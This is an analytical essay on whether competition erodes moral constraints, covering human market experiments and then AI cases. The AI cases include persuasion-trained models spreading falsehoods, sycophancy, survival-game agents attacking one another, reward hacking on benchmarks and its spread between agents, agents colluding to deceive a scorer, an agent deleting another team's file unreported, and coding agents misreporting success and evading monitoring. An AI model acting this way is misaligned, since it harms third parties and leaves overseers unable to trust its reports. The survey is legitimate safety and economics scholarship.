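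Shleifer did not expect customers to eventually reward ethical firms. Most people want cheaper shoes and do not care who makes them, and a scrupulous firm may go out of business before they start to care. He also expected regulators in weak states to fail to restrain cost-cutting competition. He hoped instead that competition would improve conduct by making societies richer, because richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both as shoppers and through law enforcement, and their moral views tend to become more inclusive. Bartling, Valero and Weber tested part of this argument in a laboratory market and found that raising consumers' incomes increased the share of socially responsible purchases.

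### Money or the life of a mouse

*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) reports an experiment in which people chose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would otherwise have killed them. Some participants decided alone whether to take 10 euros and let a mouse die. Others bargained in pairs over how to split 20 euros, and a mouse died if they reached a deal. According to *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020), 46% of those deciding alone took the money, while 72% of sellers who bargained in pairs would accept 10 euros or less. In a market of seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% of sellers would do so, and the average price of a mouse's life fell to 5.10 euros, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013).

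Luetge and Rusch (2013), in *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*, objected that the moral effects of real markets depend mostly on the rules around them. They added that competition can punish misconduct, for example when a seller loses money by refusing to serve certain groups. In reply, Falk and Szech accepted that competition may reduce discrimination but said they had studied harm to third parties. They suggested that traders learn what is normal from one another's deals, share the guilt with a partner, and tell themselves that someone else would trade if they did not (the "replacement logic").

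Another weakness of the experiment was that people who decided alone chose once, while those in the market bargained ten times, and Falk and Szech classified each seller by the lowest price they accepted in any round. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. Their participants could take a share of 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table gives the proportion of people who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

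| | Deciding alone | Bargaining in a market |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Ten rounds, by each person's lowest price | 69.4% | 74.5% |
| Ten rounds, by each person's median price | 57.1% | 56.6% |

The market made no significant difference in any row, but repetition did. About 40% of the people who decided alone ten times named the same price every time, and they were no more willing to take the money than people who chose once. The others named higher prices in some rounds than in others.

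### When someone else will do it anyway

In these markets each person could trade only one unit, so a refusal usually prevented a trade. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman relaxed this limit in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*. Every trade in their experiment cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. When participants could trade one unit each, 16% tried to make trades that would bring them only a tiny gain. When they could trade three units each, in a market scaled up to match, 32% did. When any single trader could supply or buy everything, 83% did, and the volume of trade was about what purely selfish people would have produced.

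Participants rated these trades as about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so they still thought the conduct was wrong even though they had stopped acting on that belief.

The least scrupulous traders might have produced this result by taking the business that others refused, which Ziegler and colleagues call market selection. Or scrupulous traders might have joined in because refusing seemed pointless. To tell these apart, the researchers formed markets of people whose scruples were all close to the median, and found the same erosion. They also found that people traded more when led to believe that others would replace them. Most of the effect therefore came from people changing their conduct, rather than from market selection.

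Economic theory gives some reason to expect ethics to hold up better than this. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, conclude that intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge acts by their consequences. The exceptions are highly ethical suppliers and non-profits, whose standards competition may lower. Agents that give up a lot to protect people would resemble these exceptions.

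### Paying more for a harmless product

A trader in the mouse experiment could avoid harm only by giving up the deal, but firms can often stay in business by paying more to produce more safely. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) describes a laboratory market with that option. In the working-paper version (Bartling and Weber, 2013), six firms, five buyers and five bystanders played 24 rounds. A firm could make the product at no cost, in which case its sale took 60 units from a bystander, or spend 10 units on a version that harmed no one. Either version was worth 50 units to a buyer, so purely selfish players would have traded only the cheaper one.

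In the Swiss study, about 45% of the products sold were harmless, and this share stayed stable over time. Harmless products sold at a higher price, but the premium did not cover the full 10-unit cost, so buyers and sellers shared it. When the researchers added more sellers, prices fell and the harmless share rose slightly, perhaps because buyers felt able to spend some of their savings on bystanders. Making buyers look up which products were harmful had only a small effect. In a second study, in China, harmful production was more common.

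The market tested people's preferences more than their firms' ability to survive. Each firm started every round with the same resources and could sell at most one product, so a seller who accepted a lower margin earned less but did not shrink. If profits had paid for expansion, the sellers of harmless products would have lost market share to the others unless they also found buyers more often.

### Forty-five designs for one question

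Single experiments on competition and moral behavior had produced conflicting results, so Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, measured how much the answer depends on the design. They invited research teams to devise online experiments that compared competitors with people who did not compete, then ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 participants. In one, people solved puzzles and earned ten pence for every correct answer they reported, and nobody checked their reports. Competitors received another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival. In another, competitors first tried to win £10 in a task with sliders, and then everyone decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

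On average, competition made conduct worse by about 0.085 standard deviations, less than half of the 0.2 that researchers usually call a small effect. If scores followed a bell curve, the average competitor would rank at about the 47th percentile of the group that did not compete.

The true effect also varied widely between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19, about twice the average effect. If the effects followed a bell curve, competition would improve conduct in roughly three designs out of ten, so a researcher who ran only one of these experiments could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

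Huber and colleagues examined three features that might explain the differences: what kind of conduct the experiment measured, whether winning brought money, and whether misconduct helped a person win. Together these explained at most 6.4% of the variation, though 45 designs are too few to rule out moderate effects. The participants were also strangers competing online for small sums, with no business to lose.

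### Vehicle inspections

Many American states let private garages carry out required emissions tests. Passing a car that pollutes too much pleases its owner but harms the people who breathe the exhaust. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State, where the government fixes the price, so stations cannot compete by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and the station also lost repair work as a result.

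The average pass rate was 93%, and each additional station within 0.2 miles raised it by about 0.07 percentage points. This is small, but it means that one more rival led a station to pass about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. Bennett and colleagues found several signs that the cause was cheating to keep customers:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had neighbours.
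- Competition raised pass rates for cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, but had almost no effect on newer cars.
- New stations responded about four times as strongly to nearby rivals as established ones. Of all new stations, 40% closed within a year and another 34% in the year after.

The difference between older and newer cars is encouraging. The stations competed for both, but competition did little to increase cheating where the test left less room for it.

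In Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area, competition had a much larger effect. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to study what happened when a competitor opened. The pass rate for emissions tests at existing stations rose from 90% to about 95%, so they rejected about half as many cars. Air pollution rose by about 20%. Pass rates had begun to climb at least six months before the competitor opened, apparently because stations wanted a reputation for easy passes.

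The effect was largest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most stations already had rivals and many were already lenient. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many competitors, they also found almost no effect. A small effect from adding one competitor may therefore mean that misconduct is already widespread, and cutting the number of rivals from ten to five might achieve little.

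Safety inspections also became more lenient, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers learned about the faults anyway and had them repaired, or drove more carefully. Drivers have much more at stake in whether their brakes work than in how their own exhaust affects the city's air.

### Tariff cuts and corporate responsibility

Caroline Flammer found that competition had the opposite effect on American manufacturers in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2015). She compared companies whose industries lost tariff protection between 1992 and 2005 with companies whose industries did not. Those that faced more foreign competition took on more social responsibility, and Flammer's explanation is that they wanted to stand out from their foreign rivals.

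This is good evidence that competition can encourage responsible conduct when firms expect to profit from it. It is weaker evidence about conduct that costs a firm more than it brings in, because a company looking for an advantage would choose the programmes that customers notice.

### What decides the direction

The effect of competition depends first on whether the customer gains from the violation. Drivers wanted to pass the test, so stations that broke the rules gained business. When a violation harms the customer, as with an unsafe aircraft, competition can favour good conduct. When a violation costs the firm money, as when a seller refuses customers out of prejudice, competition discourages it even if no customer objects.

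Letting customers see how firms behave can also either help or hurt moral conduct. A buyer who wants shoes made without child labor can reward a firm only if they can tell its shoes from the others. But drivers could see which stations were lenient, and chose them for it.

Finally, buyers who care about outsiders must be willing to pay enough to cover the extra cost. In the Swiss laboratory market, they covered only part of it. But their willingness can change. In a release carried by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, economists at the University of Zurich report that public discussion before a purchase led to more responsible buying in experiments with close to 2,500 people in 187 markets.

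These conditions fit the industries better than the laboratory results. Huber and colleagues could explain very little of the variation between their experiments, so the conditions are more useful for judging a particular market than for predicting how any group of competitors will behave.

### What carries over to AI agents

The customer's role is the part that applies most directly to AI systems. A client who wants to pay less tax gains from an agent that hides income, much as a driver gains from a lenient garage. If several firms offer such agents and the authorities rarely check, the agent that refuses will lose clients. The New York results suggest that this pressure would be strongest on new firms trying to win their first customers, and weakest where the task offers few ways to cheat.

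Competition removes people's moral preferences much less easily than it removes AI agents' constraints. Shleifer's shoemaker hires children but would still prefer not to, and may stop once profits recover or a law binds every firm. If the business closes, the owner still has the same values. New founders come from a population that learned its morals from parents, schools and neighbours, and bankruptcies do not affect who is born into that population. An AI agent's constraint has no such outside source unless developers keep restoring it, so evidence from people probably understates how much many generations of selection could erode constraints in AI agents.

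In the short run, AI agents might resist competitive pressure better than people do. An agent with a fixed rule need not relax it because its owner's income has fallen, or because a rival would take the job anyway. Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether they actually keep their rules under this pressure. These experiments should test the models repeatedly, since many people in the leprosy experiment who held to their standard in one round lowered it in another.

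The replacement logic is also more accurate for software. A garage can inspect only so many cars, but a company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow. Given enough computing power, one unconstrained model could serve every customer that the constrained ones turn away. AI markets could then resemble the version of the vaccine experiment in which any one trader could supply everyone, and the constrained agents' refusals would prevent little harm.

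The Swiss results depended on buyers who cared about bystanders. People may still care when AI agents do their shopping, but if those agents compare only price and quality, sellers of harmless products will lose the premium those people would have paid.

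## What competition has done to AI systems so far

Experiments on people can only suggest how AI agents would respond to competition. Since 2025, researchers have also put language models into simulated markets, and developers have had to decide which safeguards to keep under commercial pressure. In nearly all of these cases, people still choose which models to train, release and buy, so how much a human-welfare constraint disadvantages a model depends on what those people reward.

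### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o mini played 20 audience members who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version. GPT-4o then checked new messages for falsehoods and other harmful content.

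The table gives the results for text feedback. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of contests against it.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Messages with falsehoods, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
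| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. The only harm that fell was falsehood in Llama's social media posts, which became both more accurate and more popular. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. The description of one watch case did not mention its material, but the trained model advertised "soft and flexible silicone". Real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original ones in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

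These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain the models would have lost by being honest. Llama's win rate in the sales task rose by 5.9 percentage points, while falsehoods appeared in only one more pitch in every 300. Even if each of those pitches won solely because of the falsehood, they would account for about a twentieth of the gain. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation attributes at most about two-fifths of the gain to falsehoods. A seller that screened out the false messages could therefore have kept most of its new customers.

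An honest model may be at a somewhat greater disadvantage than this, because the checks would miss vague exaggerations that also helped to sell. El and Zou did not train an honest competitor, which would have measured the disadvantage directly. But if the estimate is roughly right, the models became less truthful mainly because training rewarded only the audience's choice, rather than because lying gave them a large advantage.

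### An update that users liked

Real users put similar pressure on GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. That April, OpenAI released an update that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes weakened its main training signal, which had kept the flattery in check.

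Before the launch, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's own tests also looked good, but none measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' reactions.

The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI has since said behaviour problems can block a launch even when users like the model.

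Users had favoured flattery when rating individual answers, but OpenAI acted against it once the combined effect was visible. OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, according to a statement that a user of its forum copied into *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). This complicates the idea that competition favours good conduct when misconduct harms the customer. An airline's passengers can recognise a crash, but a person who quits a job on a chatbot's flattering advice has usually rated the answer long before the consequences arrive. Nobody knows whether the update would have gained or lost users over a year, because OpenAI withdrew it within days.

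### Agents that compete to survive

The pressure on these models came from human preferences or a simulation of them. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026), agents competed for food instead. Sixteen agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved around a grid where they could gather, trade, rest or attack one another. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food every turn and died when it ran out. Their instructions gave no advice on strategy.

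| Food each agent paid per turn | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 76 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 85 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under moderate pressure, because trades rose to 29 and then fell. But each setting above 2 had only one run, so the peak could be chance. Attacks fell as food became scarcer, mainly because the agents died sooner. They made up about 12% of all actions at the lowest setting and 9% at the highest, so hardship did not make the agents much more violent. Other models may react differently. Pasichnyk cites an earlier simulation in which GPT-4o and Gemini agents attacked at rates above 80% when resources were scarce.

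In a further run, the agents competed for mates. Eight could propose reproduction and eight could accept or refuse, and offspring inherited a mixture of their parents' attributes, such as strength and charisma. The agents made 17 attempts to reproduce and sent eight messages, and none attacked another. They again needed 2 units of food per turn, so a lower food requirement cannot explain the lack of attacks. Pasichnyk suggests that attacking potential mates would have been counterproductive. This would fit Cowen's argument that AIs have a reason to please people if they need people's approval to spread. However, this run also had a smaller grid and a shorter game, and it let agents send messages, which the other runs did not.

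None of the games included people, and the agents' offspring inherited physical attributes, but their policy did not change. The experiment therefore shows how one model behaves under pressure, but not which dispositions would remain after many generations.

### What honesty costs on a test

Developers also compete on benchmarks, the standard tests that many buyers use to compare models. A model can raise its score by cheating, for instance by finding the answers online. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

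Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking challenges and audited every attempt. On average the models passed 41.5% of the challenges, but only 26.1% without cheating. All but one model cheated, some by searching for published solutions and others by reading the answer from the test's files. In the worst case, cheating inflated a model's score fivefold.

On a ranking that counted every pass, including those gained by cheating, an average model that stopped cheating would lose at most about 37% of its passes. It would lose fewer if it solved some of those tasks without looking up the answers. The loss also depends entirely on how passes are scored, and an audit like Kouremetis's would remove the advantage of cheating.

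When Kouremetis listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more with these instructions than without them. The UK's AI Security Institute had found similar behaviour that month. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models the institute tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked.

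Cheating can also pass from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, with no one to imitate. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated.

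Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when given a new task and an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had also been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

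This resembles the spread of ideas that Chassang suspected in the attack on Hugging Face. The conduct spread without any agent having to earn more, copy itself or be retrained. The earlier calculations, in which a 2% disadvantage takes hundreds of generations to reduce constrained agents to a minority, do not apply to this kind of change. A team could abandon a rule within one job because the others saw one member break it. Vaid's agents cheated on tests but did not harm anyone, so it is uncertain whether agents would abandon a refusal to hurt people as easily.

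### The argument that rivalry improves alignment

Competition has also given developers reasons to make their models better behaved. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better tools for aligning them. His main example is Petri, an AI auditor that puts another model through long, realistic scenarios designed to provoke deception, flattery or sabotage. A third model scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said this gave the company a measure of alignment it could improve step by step. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell substantially during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though not at xAI. Boudry cites Rinehart's argument and describes the trend as domestication working as promised.

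The scores show that developers can improve their models' behaviour while competing hard and making the models more capable. They are weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement. xAI faced the same competition as the others, so competition alone was not enough. Rinehart also acknowledges that the trend may not last as models become more powerful. Models that recognise a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

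In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a comparison of 20 models. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
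| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. This gave the user the space but harmed the other team, so the test partly measures how agents treat outsiders. In other scenarios, such as those where the agent tampers with the scoring, the main victim is the person relying on the result.

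The tracker contains no data on sales, prices or profits, so it cannot show that honest agents win customers. The seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the most successful AI companies, and this suggests that a low rate of cheating is compatible with success. But their success may have caused the low rate, because a company with a large income can afford more work on its models' behaviour than a small one can. Shleifer likewise expected ethical conduct from firms with profits to spare. Testing whether less cheating leads to more sales would require comparing the sales of models that were alike in price and ability but cheated at different rates.

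The ranking also depends on the test. When Gray Swan measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages, Google's newest models were among the best. The margins of error are wide too. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how quickly a developer's record can change. It began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. As in Kouremetis's experiment, the agents were judged by a test score, and they pursued it at the expense of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

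OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misalignment in GPT-6 Astra as in Sol, another of its models. But *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reproduces an exchange in which an OpenAI employee who posts as roon agreed that low rates of cheating are not the same as alignment.

Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. These rates are low for a single user, but they come from products people had chosen to use for real work, so the market had not eliminated this conduct.

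### The price of removing a skill

A developer can also protect people by removing a dangerous skill from a model, and the cost depends on who was paying for that skill. Suppose a developer leaves material about cyberattacks out of a new model's training data, and the model scores 70% on a hacking test, up from the previous version's 40% but below the 80% it would otherwise have scored.

In this invented case, the developer gives up an eighth of the score, which is a quarter of the improvement over the previous version. It would probably lose a much smaller share of its income, because most customers do not buy a model for its hacking skills. Criminals, and security testers who use the same techniques for defence, would be the most likely to leave. A rival that kept the material would gain an advantage only with them.

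Removing a skill from a model is different from training it to refuse. A model that cannot carry out an attack will not do so whatever its owner wants, but a model that scores 70% still can in most cases. If the model is open-weight, users can also try to train the missing skill back in.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Developers also limit their own conduct. Anthropic's safety policy had committed the company to pause work on more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

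This is close to Hendrycks's argument that a careful developer cannot stop others from building fitter and more selfish systems. But every developer can reason this way. If they all do, none will pause, even if each were willing to stop as long as the others did.

Among the cases so far, this is the most direct evidence that competition can weaken a constraint, because the developer itself gave competition as the reason. No customer had asked for the change. The amount of ground a developer loses by pausing helps explain why this commitment was vulnerable. If rivals grow by 20% in one generation while a paused developer does not grow, its size relative to theirs falls by about 17%. A constraint that reduced its relative size by 2% per generation would take nine generations to cause the same loss.

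### A customer that rejected the constraint

That same month, Anthropic kept two other limits that one of its largest customers, the US Defense Department, wanted it to drop. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) puts the department's contract with the company, signed in July 2025, at $200 million. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

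Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts the events as described in a later court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered it to include the words "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms, and the company refused on the 26th. In early March the Pentagon formally declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

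The government had never before publicly labelled an American company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026) reports that defence contractors also had to certify that they did not use Claude. Anthropic's chief executive replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the restriction covered only work on the department's contracts and did not affect the vast majority of customers.

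Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised and necessary. The possibility of a constraint was enough to justify excluding the product, whether or not Claude had ever refused anything. Anthropic had said in February that, to its knowledge, the two limits had not affected a single government mission.

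The commercial cost to Anthropic was small. Shortly after the dispute, its revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year, according to an article by Barbara Booth on Lightsource. The whole $200 million contract, even if paid in a single year, would have been about 1% of that. Anthropic also lost business from defence contractors that stopped using Claude, but Booth doesn't say how much.

Some consumers seem to have rewarded the refusal. On 28 February, the day after the dispute came to a head, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. Booth credits the conflict with helping the brand. Anthropic's revenue had been running at about $14 billion a year weeks earlier. Its revenue growth is poor evidence that customers rewarded the refusal, because most of the growth probably came before the dispute and Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, was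 one of its fastest-growing products.

Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers, most of whom had no reason to object to the limits. A firm that sold mainly to the military would have had to drop its limits or lose most of its income. The refusal may have protected few people, because the Pentagon needed only one capable supplier that would accept its terms. As Amodei noted, the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI within hours of moving against Anthropic.

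## Whether constrained agents can compete first and help humans later

An agent that gives money away can choose when to do it, whereas Anthropic had to answer the Pentagon within three days. Suppose the bookkeeping agent that gave 2% of its income to clinics had instead spent everything on copies for fifty periods, as its rival did. It would then have had money for 9.1 million copies instead of 3.3 million. It could have given the clinics the difference, about thirteen times what the 2% donations came to over those periods, and still been as large as if it had given from the start.

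While an agent postpones helping humans, it behaves exactly like an unconstrained rival, so competition puts it at no disadvantage. This argument works well for help that can wait, but it is much weaker for help that people need in the meantime and for refusals to harm them.

### Selection for patience

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that any agent that cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend itself, whether it wants to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of itself. He concluded that selection favours patience rather than self-interest. Patient investors end up with more wealth, and people who care about later generations may have more children to influence them. Over a thousand years, influence would pass to those who had cared about outcomes that far ahead.

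Christiano gave two reasons why history looks different. Animals plan only a short way ahead, so they need drives that make them eat and reproduce without knowing why. People also pass on their values unreliably. Children grow up with values of their own, and an expanding charitable foundation has to hire staff whose values pull it back towards those of the general population. An AI that could plan far ahead and copy its values exactly would have neither problem.

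A reader objected that the far-sighted, stable agents people manage to build in time may be less efficient than cruder rivals. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else. But he accepted that values could change for the worse during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle this above 50% but below 90%.

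Six years later, Christiano named the argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose AI systems with goals of their own control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AIs, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AIs, leaving people with 99% of the total.

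This relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. For example, an AI working for people could copy a rival's investments and pay the profits to those people. Christiano treated the assumption as a plausible default and spent most of the post on ways it could fail.

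### The survival index

Economists had already studied a similar question about investors. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, asked which investors survive in the long run when they differ in their preferences and beliefs. Their main result applies to complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event, such as a contract that pays only if it rains on a certain day. In these markets, survival depends only on an investor's patience and beliefs, not on their attitude to risk.

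A simplified version appears in Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006), where each investor has a survival index:

*s* = log *β* − *I*, with *I* = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

The discount factor *β* measures patience. It is the weight an investor gives to consumption one period later. For each possible event, *p* is the true probability and *q* is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum *I* is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct and rises as they become less accurate. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, meaning their consumption falls towards zero. Tying for the highest index does not guarantee survival.

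Suppose two investors have correct beliefs and logarithmic utility, so doubling their consumption always adds the same amount of satisfaction. One has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other 0.98. The ratio of the first investor's consumption to the second's grows by a factor of 0.99/0.98 each period. After 100 periods, the ratio is about 2.8 times its starting value, and after 1,000 periods it is more than 25,000 times that value.

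Bad judgement can outweigh patience. If the patient investor believes a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time and the market keeps offering bets on it, the error lowers that investor's index by 0.020. The extra patience raises it by only 0.010, so the patient investor vanishes.

Spending on people now slows an agent's growth in the same way impatience does. An investor with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of *β* spends a fraction 1 − *β* of its wealth each period and reinvests the rest, so it spends 1% if *β* is 0.99 and 2% if *β* is 0.98. An agent that spends 1% of its wealth on its owners and another 1% on people therefore grows at the same rate as the less patient investor. If it reinvests the second 1% to spend on people later, it grows as fast as the more patient one.

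The purpose of the spending does not affect this calculation. A company that pays 1% of its wealth to shareholders has no advantage over one that gives 1% to clinics and pays shareholders nothing. A constrained agent falls behind only rivals that spend less in total on things other than growth. The owners of many AI companies may eventually want to be paid, which would narrow the gap.

The theory has limits that matter for AI. Blume and Easley assume that the economy's total resources are bounded, and warn that their conclusions may fail if the total grows too quickly. Kogan, Ross and colleagues found in *Market Selection* (2009) that markets reliably eliminate poor forecasters if either total resources or investors' relative risk aversion is bounded, but that the result does not extend much beyond these cases. Logarithmic utility meets the condition on risk aversion, and the 0.99 and 0.98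 example works however fast the economy grows.

Incomplete markets are a more serious problem, because preferences that had no effect in complete markets can then determine who survives. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an investor who is too optimistic saves too much and comes to dominate the market. AI agents are unlikely to find insurance against every change in the law or every decision to shut them down, so their markets would be incomplete too. In such markets, a constrained agent that overestimated how much good it could do later might save more than its rival and outgrow it, while one that kept large reserves to protect people might fall behind.

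### Costs that can wait and costs that cannot

An agent can postpone gifts that would be just as useful later, but people need food while the agents are still competing. How much this sets an agent back depends on whether the cost of food grows with its income. Suppose that feeding people costs the bookkeeping agent 2% of its income in the first period and the same amount of money in every later period. Because its income grows by about 20% a period, the share it spends on food halves roughly every four periods. The agent falls behind at first, but its size settles at 88% of its rival's. If the agent had kept spending 2% of its income on food, it would have shrunk towards nothing relative to its rival.

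Keeping a fixed number of people alive might therefore be affordable in a fast-growing economy. But the cost would rise if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy, or if people expected their standard of living to keep pace with overall wealth.

Refusing to harm people is different, because a larger agent has more opportunities to profit from harm. If harmful deals would add 2% to an agent's growth in every generation, an agent that refuses them gives up that 2% however large it becomes. It also can't postpone the refusal, since a promise to stop polluting a river after the competition doesn't protect the people who drink from it now. It could take the deals and compensate people later, but then it would have abandoned this part of the constraint while competing, and some of the victims would have died before they could be compensated.

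The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed such costs in *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk. A ruthless agent can lie, cheat and steal, which a good agent's rules may forbid. The best route to power might involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent would want to avoid because they are bad in themselves. An agent that never stops to consider whether its strategy is wrong may also move faster.

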